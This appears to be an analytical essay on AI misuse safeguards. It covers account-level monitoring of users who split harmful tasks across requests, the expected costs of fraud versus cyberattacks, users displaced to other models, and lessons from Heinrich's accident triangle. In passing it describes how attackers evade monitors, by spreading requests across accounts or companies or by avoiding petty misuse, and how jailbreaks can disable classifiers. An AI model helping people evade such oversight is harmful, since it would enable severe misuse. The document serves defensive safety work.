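Account-level monitoring is the obvious defence against people who combine milder requests to cause severe harm, and Brown and colleagues tested a version of it. A standard classifier that assessed requests one at a time scored only 0.60 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on requests that formed part of a dangerous task. Training it on examples of this kind of misuse raised the score to 0.76.

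The researchers then had a model look at up to 30 of the most suspicious requests in a user's history. This raised the trained classifier's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised a larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was probably better at recognising what the requests had in common.

A score of 0.86 is useful but not enough to justify automatic bans. A detector with that score might catch 70 percent of malicious users while flagging 15 percent of innocent ones. On a service with 10 million users, it would flag about 1.5 million innocent people. A developer could use it to choose which accounts to check more carefully, much as developers use a probe that takes little compute to choose which conversations to send to a classifier.

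False alarms also rose sharply when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's traffic. The defence depends on the developer tracing all of a person's requests to one account. Someone who spreads the requests over several accounts or several companies leaves no single history for a detector to examine. Identity checks help link accounts within one company, but linking them across companies requires the companies to share information.

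### When small harms outweigh a large one

Milder misuse can also do severe damage through volume alone. Suppose that in one year a model's weak protection against fraud lets through a million frauds of $500 each. Suppose the same model also adds a 1 percent chance of a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected costs are:

- frauds: 1,000,000 × $500 = $500 million
- cyberattack: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

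The frauds cost five times as much as the expected cost of the attack, which would need a 5 percent chance of happening, rather than 1 percent, to match them. The 1 percent is also a guess, while banks and police can count frauds. On these figures, people who object that developers neglect everyday harms have a strong case.

These amounts are plausible. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI for 2024 totaled $16.6 billion, more than the hypothetical attack would cost. If AI increased those losses by 10 percent, victims would lose an extra $1.66 billion a year, more than three times the cost of the hypothetical frauds.

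#### Why many people still put the attack first

Many people would still give priority to the cyberattack because some of its effects are irreversible, such as the deaths of patients when an attack shuts down their hospital. By contrast, a bank can sometimes return stolen money, and most people can recover from losing $500.

The dollar figures leave those deaths out. If the attack would also kill 10,000 people, a 1 percent chance of it means 100 expected deaths. If society is willing to spend $10 million to prevent each expected death, the deaths add $1 billion to the attack's expected cost. The total is then $1.1 billion, more than twice the cost of the frauds.

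Another reason is that a developer can learn from frauds while they are still happening. If the million frauds are spread evenly over the year, victims lose about $42 million in the first month. If the developer and banks then find a way to stop half of the remaining frauds, the year's losses fall from $500 million to about $271 million. With the cyberattack, the first failure may cost the full $10 billion before anyone can improve the safeguard.

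The argument from learning is weaker than it sounds, however. To bring the year's fraud losses down to $100 million, the developer and the banks would have to stop about 87 percent of the frauds after the first month. Fraud also remains common despite years of experience fighting it. Irreversible harm, especially death, is the better reason to put the attack first.

#### Comparing what a safeguard would prevent

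A developer deciding where to assign its engineers also needs to know how much of each harm they could prevent. A safeguard that removed 90 percent of the risk of the cyberattack would save an expected $90 million, not counting deaths. A fraud filter would have to stop 18 percent of the frauds to save as much. That may be difficult if criminals can write the messages themselves or use another model, and a strict filter would also block legitimate business letters.

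So the developer could reasonably work on preventing the cyberattack first, even though fraud costs more in total. But the comparison can also favor working on fraud first. If a limit on accounts that send thousands of similar messages stopped 30 percent of the frauds, it would save $150 million and might inconvenience few legitimate users. A company that never makes this comparison can't justify neglecting fraud just because each case is small.

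### When a blocked person goes elsewhere

A safeguard prevents less harm if the people it blocks can get similar help from another model. FAR.AI compared leading models and found universal jailbreaks for some but not others, so an attacker has good reason to try several. A downloadable model may be even more attractive, because no company can monitor its use or withdraw it.

The earlier worked example had 100 people making a serious attempt at an attack each year. Each had a 0.1 percent chance of success without AI and a 1 percent chance with the unrestricted model, and the safeguard stopped 90 of them. It assumed that those 90 got no help from any other model. Suppose a weaker model without safeguards would give each of them a 0.4 percent chance:

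| What the 90 blocked people do | Calculation | Expected successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| None uses another model | 10 × 1% + 90 × 0.1% | 0.19 |
| Half use the weaker model | 10 × 1% + 45 × 0.4% + 45 × 0.1% | 0.325 |
| All use the weaker model | 10 × 1% + 90 × 0.4% | 0.46 |
| All use an equally capable model without safeguards | 100 × 1% | 1.0 |

Without the safeguard, the expected number of attacks is 1.0. The safeguard therefore prevents more than half of the expected attacks even if everyone it blocks moves to the weaker model, but it prevents none if they all move to an equally capable one.

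A strong safeguard at one company reduces total risk when the alternatives are less capable or when using them takes enough effort that some people give up. Running a large downloadable model requires suitable hardware and some technical skill, which may deter a novice more than an organised group. The safeguard also helps even if it only delays attackers. If other companies take a year to match the protected model, software owners have a year to repair flaws before attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

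Displacement also changes how a developer should describe what its safeguard achieves. If all 100 people would otherwise use the weaker model, there would be 0.4 expected attacks a year even if the developer had never released its better one. Releasing the better model adds 0.6 expected attacks a year without the safeguard and 0.06 with it. The safeguard still removes 90 percent of the risk the model adds, but that added risk is smaller than it would be if no alternative existed.

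Now suppose three companies offer equally capable models and two of them have strong safeguards. Attackers can all use the third, so the expected number of attacks stays at 1.0. If the third company adds an equally good safeguard and only the same ten people can get past any of the three, the number falls to 0.19. The first two safeguards were necessary for that reduction, although they had prevented no attacks by themselves. This is a good argument for common minimum standards, and against a company's claim that its own safeguard would be pointless because attackers can go elsewhere.

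The results from Kaunismaa and colleagues complicate the case for protecting only the best model. If a weaker model can learn from the protected model's permitted answers, the 0.4 percent chance in the example will rise over time, and the safeguard will prevent fewer attacks. The developer also has no record of what people do after they move to a downloadable model, which could make a serious project harder to notice. Losing that record is probably acceptable when the protected model would have helped much more than the downloadable one, but it is harder to justify when they would have helped about equally.

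People blocked from using a model for milder harms tend to switch to other tools more often than those blocked from severe ones. Writing a convincing scam email takes much less capability than solving a difficult laboratory problem, so a blocked scammer can probably find an adequate substitute. This supports concentrating the strongest safeguards on severe harms, where the best models can provide the most additional help.

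### Do minor incidents warn of severe ones?

If minor misuse reliably warned of severe misuse, a developer could learn about rare disasters by counting minor cases. Workplace safety specialists have argued about a similar idea since 1931, when Herbert William Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published what became known as the accident triangle. For every accident that caused a major injury, he counted 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none.

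According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Heinrich reviewed 75,000 cases, but his original files no longer exist, so nobody can check his ratio of minor to major accidents. Minor accidents could be far more common than major ones even if the two had nothing in common, so the ratio doesn't show that they have the same causes or that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones. Many safety managers drew both conclusions from it.

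#### Evidence against the triangle

In the United States, the rate of reportable non-fatal injuries fell by 51 percent over 15 years, while the rate of deaths at work fell by only 25.5 percent. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, published by the American Society of Safety Professionals, cites these figures and reports a study of seven multinational companies that tried to explain the difference. The researchers judged that only 21 percent of reported cases could realistically have led to death or a life-changing injury. A worker who breaks a foot on a rock in the car park and one whose foot is run over by a forklift may be recorded as having the same injury, but only the second came close to dying.

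Cases with the potential for serious harm also had different causes from the rest. In a sample of 90 cases, 42 percent of those with serious potential involved failures in life-saving rules and programmes, compared with none of the others. Other human factors explained 11 percent of the cases with serious potential and 74 percent of those without it. The sample was small, and the study deliberately left out disasters that killed several people, which are the closest parallel to severe misuse of AI.

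The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that BP's executives had relied too much on injury statistics to judge how safe their sites were. Managers had concentrated on slips, falls and vehicle accidents while the equipment that handled flammable liquids deteriorated.

#### Which minor incidents do give warning

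Texas City also had many warnings of another kind. The same equipment had released flammable vapour at least eight times before, and the refinery had investigated only three of those releases. None caused injuries that would have stood out in the injury figures, but each was an early version of the eventual accident.

*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in data from 27,466 American mines from 2000 to 2012. It tested whether one year's incidents predicted a death in the next. After adjustment for hours worked, each permanently disabling injury raised the probability of a fatal accident by 37 percent, and each near miss raised it by 2 percent. Injuries of intermediate severity had no clear effect.

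A strict version of the triangle can't explain why near misses would predict deaths when moderately severe injuries don't. The likely explanation is that near misses include events that can kill. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, list the events that mines must report even if nobody is hurt, among them roof falls, fires, explosions and trapped workers. Handling materials, by contrast, caused about a third of the less serious injuries but was not among the ten leading causes of death.

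Moore and colleagues conclude that the triangle exists in mining, but its shape depends on how analysts define severity. When they grouped mines by total working days lost to injury, the risk of a later death rose with each group. A mine with more than 100 lost days was 2.69 times as likely to have a fatal accident the following year as one with none, after allowing for hours worked. General carelessness at a mine may therefore give some warning of fatal accidents, even if most individual injuries do not.

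#### What this means for watching minor misuse

Heinrich's view implies that a developer should track all minor misuse and try to reduce it, because fewer scams and petty jailbreaks would mean fewer severe attacks. If his critics are right, a fall in scams is almost no evidence about the risk from weapons. Worse, it could reassure managers, as low injury rates reassured BP's executives.

The critics' view fits partial safeguards better because developers use different systems to protect against mild and severe harms. A scam email that gets past a model's refusal training doesn't mean that the classifier for biological weapons is weak. But some mild incidents share a cause with severe ones. For example, a jailbreak that switches off the weapons classifier is a near miss even if the user only asks for a rude poem.

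The refining industry responded to Texas City by measuring the two kinds of danger separately. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes an industry standard, first published in 2010, that covers warning signs of disaster. BP began to track fires, gas releases and overdue inspections. An AI developer might similarly track partial answers to weapons requests, stolen logins for vetted accounts, and suspicious accounts that staff took too long to review.

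ASSP also recommends marking every reported injury according to whether it could have been serious. A developer could do the same with misuse by asking what the same technique would have produced if the user had wanted something worse. Without that mark, the important cases are easy to overlook. If a company records 100,000 incidents of minor misuse in a year and 20 near misses involving weapons, doubling the near misses raises the total by only 0.02 percent.

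The comparison with accidents is limited because attackers may try to avoid detection. Someone planning a severe attack may avoid petty misuse so as not to lose their account, and may ask only questions that look harmless. Near misses can reveal weak safeguards and careless attackers, but a careful attacker may not cause any.
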